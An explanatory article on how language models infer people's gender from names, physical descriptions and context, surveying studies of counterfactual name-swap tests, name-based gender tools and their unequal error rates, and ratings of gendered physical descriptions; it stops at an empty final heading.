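# How language models infer gender from names, descriptions and writing style, and the harm this can do

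## What does it mean for a language model to infer someone's gender?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them. People use them to get advice, draft letters and write stories. Organisations use them to summarise, translate and sort documents about people. Much of this text does not state somebody's gender, but the output often treats that person as a woman or a man anyway. A model infers gender when it treats a person as having a particular gender that nobody stated, whether or not the output mentions it. The feature of the text that prompts the inference is called the cue, and it may be a first name, a physical description, a writing style or a topic. When the text does not make the person's gender clear, a model may use a default, such as "he" for an unnamed engineer.

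A language model infers someone's gender when a cue shifts its output, or the numbers inside it, towards one gender. This doesn't require the model to believe anything.

### How a language model produces text

A language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of books, articles and web pages. If engineers in those texts are mostly "he", the model tends to give "he" a higher probability than "she" when the text is about an engineer.

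Suppose the text so far is "The engineer picked up the phone and said that", and an imaginary model gives "he" a probability of 40% and "she" 12%. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "he" every time. Software that samples tokens according to their probabilities will write "she" in a little under a quarter of the cases where either pronoun comes up. So a setting that users rarely see can turn a moderate preference in the model into an absolute one in its output.

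Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to avoid some kinds of answer, partly through reinforcement learning, which pushes the model towards answers that score well, often with human raters. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's models by its own staff, gives an example of what this can change. The researchers asked a small model, GPT-4o mini, a question from a public collection of chats, "What is 44:4", under two different user names. Before reinforcement learning, the answer to "Melissa" mentioned a ratio of adults to infants, and the answer to "Anthony" mentioned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, the model told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The paper notes that one pair of answers can differ by chance. But across four models and a range of tasks, it estimates that the biases it measured,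 which follow from a user's name, were roughly three to twelve times smaller after reinforcement learning.

### A person's gender, a word's gender and a reader's assumption

"Gender" can mean three different things in this subject. One is the gender of an actual person. How people identify, how they express their gender and how others perceive it may differ, and Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, criticize researchers for often conflating them. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, set out the principle of gender self-determination, which holds that each person is the final authority on their own gender identity.

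Grammatical gender is a property of words. It sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with, and a noun's class can differ from the gender of the person it refers to. The Russian noun for "doctor" is grammatically masculine even when the doctor is a woman. Most linguists think English has no grammatical gender, though it has words with gender in their meaning ("mother", "Mrs") and pronouns that mark it ("she", "he").

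A reader can also assume someone's gender. Cao and Daumé give the example "My cousin is a librarian", from which many English speakers will conclude that the cousin is a woman. Neither "cousin" nor "librarian" is gendered in grammar or dictionary meaning, so the conclusion comes from expectations about who works in libraries. The linguist Ackerman argues in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference* that English speakers match pronouns to people mainly through this sort of mental classification.

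A language model's gender inference is like a reader's assumption about someone's gender, so it can be confident, widely shared and wrong. If it leads the model to use a pronoun, title or other word that does not match the gender a person identifies with, the model has misgendered them. Even a correct pronoun does not show that the inferred gender is right, because pronouns and gender do not correspond one to one. Cao and Daumé give the example of some men who perform in drag, who are "she" on stage and "he" off it. Gautam and colleagues argue that nobody can work out how often a system is right about people's identities without asking them.

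### The user and the person in the text

A language model may infer the gender of the user, who writes to it, or of a person the text is about. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges "third-person fairness". They note that most earlier research dealt with loan applicants, defendants and job candidates, whereas people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

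A single message can involve both. In their example, a woman called Lakisha asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. An inference about Lakisha's gender might affect how the chatbot explains things to her, while one about Emily's might affect which qualities the letter praises, and Emily never sees the conversation. The chatbot can infer Emily's gender only from her name and what Lakisha writes about her, whereas the cues about Lakisha are her writing style, the topic and perhaps a name stored from an earlier chat.

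When a model infers a user's gender and changes its answer to match, it is doing what researchers call implicit personalization. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with the politics it infers, describes this as deducing users' backgrounds from subtle cues in their prompts and adjusting the responses to match. Users may not know that this is happening.

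### Open and hidden inferences

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "My cousin Alex is good at chemistry and patient with children. What job would suit?" The chatbot might reply, "She would make a wonderful children's nurse." The pronoun shows that the chatbot has inferred Alex is female, and the user can correct it. Or the chatbot might reply, "Children's nursing would be a good fit." This reply has no gendered words, but it may depend on the same inference, or only on Alex's skill at chemistry and patience with children, and neither the user nor Alex can tell which.

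*DAIQ* (2025), an audit of the demographic guesses that models make from plain questions, warns of this kind of "silent personalization." It also warns that when a model states its guess, other software may store the guess and act on it, building a profile that the user cannot inspect or correct.

### The counterfactual test

Researchers can test whether a cue makes a difference by changing only that cue in a prompt and comparing many answers to each version. This is called a counterfactual test. In the invented example, a researcher might ask about "my cousin Emily" and "my cousin Oliver" a hundred times each. If nursing came up 60 times for Emily and 35 times for Oliver, the name would be the likely reason, since nothing else in the prompt changed. A single pair of answers shows almost nothing, because the software draws tokens at random and nursing will sometimes come up for Oliver and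 medicine for Emily.

The method is older than chatbots. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications under different names. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

Eloundou and colleagues applied the idea to a request for five simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of educational and engineering projects varied with the user's name. When they changed "5" to "some", the mix was the same for both names. A result for one wording may not hold for another that readers would consider equivalent, so a persuasive test needs many prompts as well as many answers.

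Swapping names has other limits. Only the first message of a chat can be replayed faithfully, because a different first answer would have led the user to write something different next. The method also misses whatever a model picks up from writing style or topic. Names hint at race, religion and age too, so changing a name may alter more than gender. A difference between answers is also not unfair by itself. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which discusses software that labels photographs, notes that tests of this kind assume the altered feature should not affect the output. That assumption is easy to defend for a first name in a career question, but it needs an argument in other cases.

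### Representational and allocative harm

The usual vocabulary for such arguments comes from a 2017 conference paper, "The Problem With Bias", by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of harm. Allocative harm arises when a system distributes resources (such as credit) or opportunities (such as jobs) unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

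Cao and Daumé give examples of representational and allocative harm. A translation program that has to choose a pronoun may misgender the person a document is about, which is a representational harm. A program that extracts work histories from résumés may fail to link a candidate to the jobs he held before he transitioned and changed his pronouns. He then looks less experienced than he is and may not be hired, which is an allocative harm. Researchers have measured misgendering in some studies and hiring decisions in others, and a result about one does not apply to the other.

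That caution is necessary because researchers have often blurred the two. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some researchers justified their work on stereotypes by citing effects on résumé screening that they had not measured. Blodgett and colleagues argue that work on stereotypes doesn't need this justification. Language helps to keep social groups in their places, they say, so a system that spreads stereotypes does harm even if no one loses a job through it.

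*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds quality-of-service harm, where a system performs worse for some groups of users than for others. This is hard to separate from allocative harm because useful advice is a resource. A chatbot that gives men vaguer health advice than women distributes that resource unequally.

Representational harm is the harder of the two main terms to define. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) object that people use it sometimes for a system's behaviour and sometimes for the effects of that behaviour. They use it only for the effects, especially the strengthening of a harmful social hierarchy, and treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as the behaviours that cause those effects. In their account, even praise can be a stereotype, such as praise for women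 as natural carers.

Researchers disagree about who suffers the harm. Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms affect the standing of whole groups, not specific individuals. They treat denying someone the chance to self-identify as a separate concern that can lead to representational harm. Gautam and colleagues emphasise the individual as well, and list damage to autonomy and dignity and psychological harm among the effects of misgendering. For a user whom a chatbot has called by the wrong title, the harm to the individual is surely more pressing, and a definition that left it out would miss much of what people object to.

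### What word associations leave out

Much research on gender bias measures associations between words, such as how strongly a model links "woman" with "nurse". Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) argue in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* that this is too shallow, because harm can also come from how a model builds the categories "woman" and "man". They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that language helps create the genders people regard as possible. In one early attempt to remove bias, for example, the designers deleted the link between "woman" and "homemaker" but deliberately kept one that paired "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer, so the model's categories still excluded men with ovaries.

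Hafner and colleagues tested 16 publicly available models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. They gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of seven endings, from "a man" and "a woman" to "nonbinary" and "genderfluid". For comparison, they did the same with 47 unrelated nouns, such as "courthouse". No model ranked any other ending above both "a man" and "a woman". Several gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term from Indigenous North American cultures) a lower probability than the typical unrelated noun. Larger models associated gender with sex characteristics more strongly. On a scale where zero means no preference for the conventional pairings, the smallest model scored 0.42 and one of the largest scored 3.22. In another test, which used 110 illnesses, replacing "a man" in a sentence with words such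 as "transgender" and "nonbinary" tended to raise the probability of mental illnesses relative to physical ones.

These are probabilities for fixed English fragments, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to a chatbot's conversations. A model that merely tracked how common each pairing is among people would also rank "a man" first after "testosterone". But population figures cannot explain why "genderfluid" should be a less likely description of a person than "courthouse". The illness results are harder to interpret because the paper does not compare them with medical statistics.

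The critique also applies to the counterfactual test. A researcher who swaps "Emily" for "Oliver" and gets identical answers has shown that the model treats women and men alike. But the model may still classify every user as one or the other, and it would then misclassify a non-binary user with either name.

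## How does a model get gender from a name, and how often is it wrong?

A language model learns to associate names with gender from its training text. "Emily" often appears near "she", "her" and "Ms", and "Oliver" near "he", "his" and "Mr", so training makes the matching words more probable after each name. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how well language models handle pronouns, found that models predicted feminine pronouns much more accurately for people with feminine names than for people with masculine ones. It also tested neopronouns, which some non-binary people use instead of "she" or "he". The ten names for which models predicted neopronouns most accurately were all unisex, and the ten with the lowest accuracy were mostly gendered. The study attributes this to the models having memorised which pronouns go with which names.

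How much a model has to memorise depends on the language. Du and Zhang (2024), in *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research*, point out that English and German have distinct lists of male and female names. Many Italian names mark gender by their endings, "-a" for women and "-o" for men, which could help a model with a name it has rarely seen. In Chinese names, the meaning of the characters hints at gender.

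Researchers can test whether a model represents a name's gender by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) put 80 first names, each statistically strongly associated with one gender, into film dialogues and probed how Llama 2 7B represented them. The probe identified the associated gender with 99.9% accuracy for names associated with White people, 96.4% for Black names and 80.5% for Hispanic names. Its accuracy for Asian names was 53.3%, no better than always guessing the more common gender.

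This information also affected the model's output. When the researchers asked it what relationship the two speakers had, it recognised fewer romances if both names were of the same gender. The gap between two women's names and a mixed pair was smaller for Asian and Hispanic names, as one would expect if the model was worse at inferring gender from them.

A name's gender may be harder to recover from a model when the name is part of a longer message. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed prompts that ended with a first name and recovered the name's gender with 72% accuracy, compared with 99% for whether the wording was associated with women or men.

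### Rare names and split names

A model learns less about names that are rare in its training data, and it may also receive them in pieces. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, keeps common strings whole and splits others. It may keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The model can then link what it learns about Emilys directly to one token, but it has to recognize "Emilee" from a combination of tokens that also occur in other words.

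Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran almost half a million first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all of them. Among 7,469 more common names with reliable demographic data, 49.8% of the male-associated names were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the female-associated ones. The share was highest for names associated with White men (64.8%) and lowest for names associated with Black women (12.1%). After adjusting for the names' rarity and length, the odds that a name was a single token were still 3.36 times as high for male names. One possible reason is that the study measured how many voters have a name, while tokenizers depend on how often it appears in print, and writers have written more about men.

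Nayeem and Rafiei then paired whole names with split ones from the same gender and racial group, matching them for frequency and length. Three models assigned systematically different probabilities to words such as "excellent" in a fellowship application and "worried" in a medical assessment, depending on whether the name was whole or split. The researchers do not conclude that splitting causes this, because they could not see how often each name occurred in the training data. The results also do not show that models misread the gender of split names more often, though rare spellings are unlikely to make the task easier.

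### From a share of bearers to a pronoun

The usual way to estimate a name's gender is to take the share of people with that name who are women or men. The figures often come from birth registers, such as the US Social Security Administration's baby-name records. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example that if 77% of the Leslies in the records are women, a new Leslie has a 77% chance of being a woman.

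That holds only if the new Leslie comes from a population like the one in the records. Andrea is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy. The mix can also vary widely within one profession. Lockhart and colleagues note that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Applying the gender shares from birth records to all three groups would probably undercount women in the section on sex and gender and overcount them in mathematical sociology. US birth statistics also record no babies as non-binary, so they can't be used to infer from a name that an adult is non-binary.

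An illustrative calculation shows how a name combines with another cue. Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain name are men, and that 12% of nurses are men. Start from even odds, so that before any cue the person is as likely to be a man as a woman. Treat the cues as independent, which means that men with this name are as likely to be nurses as other men are, and the same for women. The odds then multiply:

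odds of a man = 1 × (70 ÷ 30) × (12 ÷ 88) ≈ 0.32

Odds of 0.32 to 1 are a probability of 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or about 24%. The name alone favoured "he", but with the job included, "she" is more likely.

Suppose a hundred nurses have this name, 24 of them men who use "he" and 76 of them women who use "she". A model that always writes the likelier pronoun will write "she" for all of them. It will be wrong about all 24 men, and no male nurses with this name will appear in its output. Sampling the pronoun in proportion to its probability would produce more mistakes in total, but they would affect about 18 of the men and 18 of the women. Always choosing the likelier pronoun therefore makes the fewest mistakes, but all of them affect the smaller group.

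The software that researchers use to guess gender from names often works the same way. It labels every Leslie a woman and so gets 23% wrong. Lockhart and colleagues recommend that researchers who only need totals count each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman, which avoids much of this distortion. A model writing a letter about one Leslie can't do this, but it can use "they" or repeat the name.

The probabilities a model gives to pronouns can be badly off. When a well-calibrated model gives pronouns a 70% probability, they are right 70% of the time. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) checked this with sentences about stereotyped occupations and found that most models were worse calibrated for female pronouns. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of sentences was 7% for male pronouns and 93% for female ones. The figures depend on the test, since calibration for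 male pronouns was worse on a second set of sentences.

### Names that do not settle the matter

A name like Leslie is harder for a model than Emily or Oliver, and the best answer to a question about its gender may be that the name doesn't show it. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would give that answer. The researchers took first names from birth records in the United States, the Canadian province of Alberta, and France. They called a name neutral for a given year if at least 10% of the babies given it were girls and at least 10% were boys, and female or male if at least 85% were of that sex. (The definitions overlap, since a name that is 88% female fits two of them.) They then asked five models to label each name as male, female or neutral. The table gives the percentage of names each model labelled correctly in the US data.

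| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 |

Three of the five models gave most neutral names a gender even though "neutral" was one of the permitted answers. Llama 2 instead called almost every name neutral. You et al. suggest that its post-training, which rewarded inclusive answers, may be responsible. Llama 2's 99.7% score on neutral names therefore doesn't show that it can recognise them, because a model that calls almost every name neutral will get almost all the neutral ones right. Results were worse for French names, with GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku recognising between 7% and 14% of the neutral ones.

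Models can learn to recognise neutral names. BERT, a much smaller and older model, got 90.6% of the neutral US names right after the researchers trained it on labelled examples. But those examples also taught BERT where the researchers drew the line, while the other models had to guess what "neutral" meant. A name that is 80% female counts as neutral in this test, though many people would call it a woman's name.

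The gender associated with a name can also change over time. In US records, Victory was a male name in 1933, a female name in 2000 and neutral in 2016. Giving models a birth year mostly did not help them account for such changes. Claude 3 Haiku's score on neutral US names fell from 30.0% to 7.0% when the prompt included the year, while Mixtral's rose slightly. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the study is best read as a record of how older models performed. Newer tests have used a harder set of names.

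### Whose names are misread most

Lockhart and colleagues measured errors against what people said about themselves. They emailed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 answered questions about their gender, ethnicity and background. They then ran the names through four conventional tools that, like language models, draw on the link between names and gender. The most popular, Genderize.io, was wrong about only 4.6% of the people it labelled.

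The error rate differed widely between the groups included in that average. The tool misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. It was wrong about 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was wrong about all 139 non-binary people, since it can only answer "male" or "female". It misgendered 57% of transgender people, but 92% of those errors concerned people who were also non-binary, and the rate among transgender men was 8%. Among people who had changed their first name, it misgendered 9% of women and 1% of men. Raising the tool's confidence threshold to 99% did not remove the differences between groups.

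Error rates were much higher for Chinese and Vietnamese people, and to a lesser extent Koreans, than for Indian or Japanese people. A major cause is the way English-language databases write their names. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, records the sound of a character but not its meaning, and databases usually drop the tone as well. Du and Zhang give the example of "yan", which can stand for a character meaning "beautiful" that is common in women's names or one meaning "flame" that is common in men's. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of Zhang Wei, which can be a man's name or a woman's, and the characters would show which. Many databases also strip the accents from letters, which removes the tone marks from Vietnamese names.

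Du and Zhang found that three commercial tools were wrong 7 to 12 times as often about Pinyin names as about European ones. Genderize.io's error rate on Pinyin names was 38%. Du and Zhang trained a model to guess a name's Chinese characters as well as its gender, which gave a relative improvement of 10 to 20% over the commercial services. No tool can infer gender from every Pinyin name, because men and women share many of the spellings. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) ran researchers' names through several tools and found that the tools recognised far fewer Eastern names than Western ones.

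The problem also occurs outside East Asia. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used two commercial tools to label names that language models had produced. The tools' labels differed for 13% of the Persian names and 3% of the English ones. Studies of gender bias in languages other than English therefore start with less reliable gender labels.

The most recent test of language models, *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), found that some now usually decline to guess a gender. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 Pinyin given names, many of them chosen because they are ambiguous. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 92% of the names and Gemini for 72%, and Qwen labelled only 8%. Always choosing the majority gender would be right, on average, for 79.7% of a name's bearers, and no method that sees only the name can do better. On the most ambiguous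 names, both the language models and the conventional tools were right for 51 or 52% of bearers, where the best possible score was 55.5%. On names where more than 80% of bearers share a gender, Haiku and Gemini picked the majority gender about 95% of the time when they gave an answer, compared with 81% for Genderize.io.

Part of this success comes from skipping the harder names. Haiku and Genderize.io did equally well on the 735 names they both labelled. Gemini still did better than Genderize.io on the names they both labelled, by 88% to 81%. Skipping names also made Haiku less useful for mostly female names, since it labelled only 10% of them as female and left nearly all the rest unlabelled. Pipal and colleagues also tested 300 political scientists, most of them with Western names, whom an assistant had classified from public profiles. Every tool and model matched the assistant for more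 than 97% of the people it labelled.

Recent models are accurate on common Western names and, at least when asked for a label, often decline to label names from which they can infer little. Declining is harder in a letter or a story, where English sentences often need a pronoun. A model that answers "Unknown" to a direct question might still write "he" in a letter.

### People also lean towards "he"

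Human readers do not simply follow a name's statistics either. In *Biased inferences about gender from names*, Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024) asked 457 Americans to finish short texts such as "Jordan woke up early to walk the dog. After making coffee". Depending on the group, the character had a first name, a surname or both. The 21 first names ranged from clearly masculine to clearly feminine and leaned very slightly feminine overall.

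When participants saw only a surname, they wrote "he" in 82% of their answers and "she" in 8%. Some may have meant "he" to cover everyone, so another experiment had 1,351 people read short stories and later recall each character's gender. When the stories gave only a surname, they recalled a man 80% of the time and a woman 13%. Part of this may be a sensible inference, because English speakers do refer to men by surname more often than women. But that cannot explain the results for first names, where "she" overtook "he" only once a name leaned somewhat feminine, not at the midpoint between masculine and feminine. For pronouns, this result weakened when the researchers excluded answers with no gendered pronoun, but it held up in the recall experiment. Longer stories that repeated the character's name reduced the bias without removing it.

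Gardner and Brown-Schmidt also describe earlier research in which people's wording was more male than common beliefs would predict. In one study, one group estimated that 49% of bakers are women, but a separate group writing endings for stories about a baker used "she" only about 30% of the time. If writers in general do this, training text will contain a higher proportion of men than the world it describes, and a model that copied the text perfectly would still be biased.

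Language models don't necessarily show the same male default with first names. In the US results of You and colleagues, every model recognised female names at least as often as male ones. The human experiments are better evidence of where a male default could come from than of how strong it is in any given model.

### Can a name stand in for a person's gender?

Gautam and colleagues argue that better accuracy would not solve the underlying problem. Parents usually choose a name at birth, so it is evidence about the parents and their customs, not about the person's own identity. People who choose their own names may avoid ones that signal gender. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had picked a neutral one. Error rates measured in one population also apply poorly to others. The figures from Lockhart and colleagues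 describe social scientists, mostly in the United States, and would be little use for a service whose users live in India.

They also see no good way to handle uninformative names. Giving everyone the majority label produces the lopsided errors of the nurse example, and leaving such names out changes who is in the data. Pipal and colleagues measured how much error omission can cause, using race instead of gender. Among North Carolina voters, White people were on average 4.3 years older than Black people. Claude Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, and 4.4 of those years came from the voters it had left unlabelled.

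Gautam and colleagues conclude that inferring real people's identities from their names is unacceptable, even in research that aims at fairness. Lockhart and colleagues accept estimates for whole groups if researchers check them against a survey of the same population, but they say that sometimes researchers should not use the method at all.

The objection is weaker against experiments on language models. A researcher who swaps "Emily" for "Oliver" in a prompt is testing how the system treats people with each name, and doesn't need to know the gender of any real Emily. An employer or a chatbot may treat Emily as a woman whether or not she is one. Lockhart and colleagues make the same distinction and consider names a suitable measure when the subject is how others perceive someone. Gautam and colleagues accept tests of what models associate with names, such as whether "Marius" goes with "he".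 They are more reluctant to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people with gendered names, because this reinforces the idea that a name reveals a gender.

This defence seems right, but it limits what such an experiment can show. Names differ in more than gender, including in their number of tokens, so a difference between the answers for Emily and Oliver may not come from gender. Unchanged answers are even harder to interpret. Llama 2 held almost no readable gender information for the Asian names that Sancheti and colleagues tried, so swapping a man's name for a woman's from that list could leave the answers unchanged because the model had not inferred the gender of either. Researchers need to check that the model can distinguish the names by gender before they take equal answers as evidence that it treats women and men equally.

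## Can a physical description convey gender without naming it?

A description can tell a reader what a person looks like without using their name or any gendered word. Blind people rely on written descriptions of photographs, which many hear through screen readers that read web pages aloud. Software now writes some of these descriptions. When a describer can't check how a person identifies, researchers in accessibility and AI ethics commonly advise stating what is visible, such as "short hair", and leaving out "she" and "he".

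### The advice to describe and not label

For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen-reader users, all non-binary, transgender or people of colour. The participants wanted describers to use people's own words for themselves wherever possible. When the describer could not confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels. Two participants who ran groups that help people write descriptions said that mentioning clothes, accessories and hairstyles can help both the describer and the reader avoid assuming a gender.

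Experience shaped these views. Nineteen participants knew that others had misjudged their race or gender, and nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said this affected them particularly badly. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried the Seeing AI app on photographs of themselves, and it sometimes described a happy 35-year-old woman and sometimes a happy 50-year-old man.

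Some participants had reservations. Two thought that a sighted describer who assumes something about someone's identity should share that assumption with blind readers. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly. Bennett and colleagues recruited through activist groups, so their participants may not be typical. In research that Microsoft summarised, blind people and people with low vision wanted different details in different places, which on social media and dating sites could include a person's perceived gender.

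Foad Hamidi, Morgan Scheuerman and their co-authors had already criticised software that classifies gender from faces. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, summarise the objections that such software often misidentifies non-binary people and treats gender as fixed and binary. Facebook left gender words out of the automatic image descriptions it launched in 2016, reasoning that gender is more complex and personal than a photograph can show. Google removed "man" and "woman" from the labels its image service returns in 2020. But *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of how blind people use the app Be My AI, notes that the app calls people "woman" or "man". Three participants said it had got someone's gender wrong.

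A description that leaves out the gender label can still contain clues to gender. Facebook's system, for example, could still report a beard or jewellery. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York tells its writers to describe features when they do not know a person's gender, and acknowledges that these "inadvertently tend to indicate masculine or feminine characteristics". Hanley and colleagues describe a caption containing only "person" and "red nail polish". A sighted viewer would see many other details, but a blind reader has only the caption and may infer too much from the nail polish.

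The advice can serve two purposes. One is to stop the describer from claiming something about someone's identity that a photograph can't support, while letting blind readers draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do. Hanley and colleagues suggest that withholding the clues blind readers would use to do this might be paternalistic. The other purpose is to keep readers from assuming a gender at all, which works only if the physical descriptions are neutral.

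### Measuring what a description suggests

In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether physical descriptions that don't name a gender can still convey one. They collected 316 short phrases, such as "a chiseled jawline", in a dataset called GAPA (Gender Associations of Physical Attributes). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 supplied 170 of them, and 96 came from six popular novels, including the first *Harry Potter* and *Twilight* books. People wrote the other 50 after looking at pictures of faces.

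The researchers then collected 14,706 ratings from 304 people in the United States. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely someone was to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the attribute. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender, so no one compared the three directly.

Wan and colleagues calculated two measures from the ratings. A phrase's association with a gender is its average rating for that gender. Its distinctiveness is the gap between its highest and second-highest averages. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two measures differ.

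| Phrase | Woman | Man | Non-binary person | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a chiseled jawline" | 3.1 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| "brown eyes" | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

In this example, the phrases about the jawline and brown eyes are both strongly associated with men, but a reader can infer much about gender only from the jawline, because people would readily describe anyone as having brown eyes.

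Participants associated 53% of the real phrases, about 167 of 316, significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. At the conventional 5% threshold the researchers used, only about 16 phrases would qualify by chance, so most of these differences are probably real. Some of the other 47% may also lean slightly toward one gender, but each phrase received only about 16 ratings per gender, which is too few to detect a small difference.

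The clearest differences were between women and men. When a phrase scored highest for one and lowest for the other, the difference was significant about 70% of the time. Few phrases scored highest for non-binary people, and participants agreed least when rating this group. Wan and colleagues suggest that Americans may not share an idea of what a non-binary person looks like.

The 53% also depends on which phrases the researchers chose. Some came from people asked which features made a face look like a woman's, a man's or a non-binary person's, so these phrases were naturally gendered. Others came from novels, where writers have many other reasons to mention someone's eyes. The correlation between the ratings for women and for men was −0.61 for the first set and 0.27 for the second, on a scale from −1, where one rises as the other falls, to 1, where they rise together.

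On average, phrases scored 4.50 for women, 4.29 for men and 3.98 for non-binary people. Women's lead over men came entirely from the phrases that the language models supplied, which scored 4.71 for women and 4.25 for men. The other two sets scored slightly higher for men. When asked to list physical attributes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 seem to have produced a list that leaned towards women.

### From a rating to a reader's guess

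The participants knew the gender and judged whether someone would mention the feature, whereas a caption's reader knows the feature and may guess the gender. Suppose that people mention a strong jaw when they describe 30% of men and 10% of women. A reader who starts from even odds and sees "a strong jaw" should then put the probability that the person is a man at 75%. If people mentioned it for 30% of men and 30% of women, the reader could infer nothing about gender from it. So distinctiveness is a better guide than association to what a reader could infer. But nobody in the study guessed a gender from a phrase, so the ratings don't measure how often readers would.

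The question was also about what people would say, not what is true. A high rating for women on "long eyelashes" might reflect a stereotype, how many women have long eyelashes, or a habit of mentioning women's eyelashes more than men's. Any of these could lead a reader to think of a woman, but the ratings can't show how often the reader would be right.

Participants saw each phrase alone, whereas a real description usually lists several features. Several weak clues can add up to a strong one, as with the name and the job in the nurse example. Features can also suggest different genders, and Hanley and colleagues note that "long hair" might suggest something different when the caption also mentions a guitar. All participants were native English speakers living in the United States, and ideas about which hairstyles or jewellery suit men vary between countries.

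Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict the human ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with ratings it had not seen. They then applied it to descriptions of characters in 100 works of fiction from before 1923. With the pronouns removed, male characters' features still scored higher for men than for women, and female characters' features scored higher for women. Male authors also gave their male characters slightly less feminine features than female authors did (4.06 against 4.22). The scores reflect how Americans today would read these phrases, not what the writers meant.

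### How closely models match people

Wan and colleagues asked 16 language models the same question, requesting a single number from each. The models' ratings clustered between 3 and 5, and they gave 6 or 7 less often than people did. A model can use a narrower range of ratings and still rank the phrases much as people do, so the researchers relied mainly on correlation with the average human rating. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had the highest correlation, averaging 0.669 across the three genders. A correlation of that size accounts for a little under half of the variation in the human ratings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest, at 0.173. Commercial models as a group did only slightly better than publicly available ones.

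No model could reach a correlation of 1, because the human averages contain chance variation. The highest expected score is the square root of the share of variation that reflects real differences between phrases. If that share were 81%, even a perfect model would score about 0.9. The researchers also used an easier benchmark, the correlation between a typical participant's ratings and the average of everyone else's.

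They conclude that models match people least well on men. This seems true only relative to those human benchmarks. In the detailed results for nine of the models, the correlation was always lowest for non-binary people. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. But the participants also disagreed most about non-binary people, so a model with a low score for that group can still do as well as a typical person. The participants agreed more about men, and the models fell short of that agreement.

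Post-training brought the models' ratings closer to people's but did not consistently improve how the models ranked the phrases. Llama 3 8B's typical error on phrases about women fell from 2.72 points to 1.75, but its correlation with people's ratings also fell, from 0.58 to 0.49. Post-training appears to have changed how the models use the rating scale more than which features they connect with women or men.

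### Refusals about non-binary people

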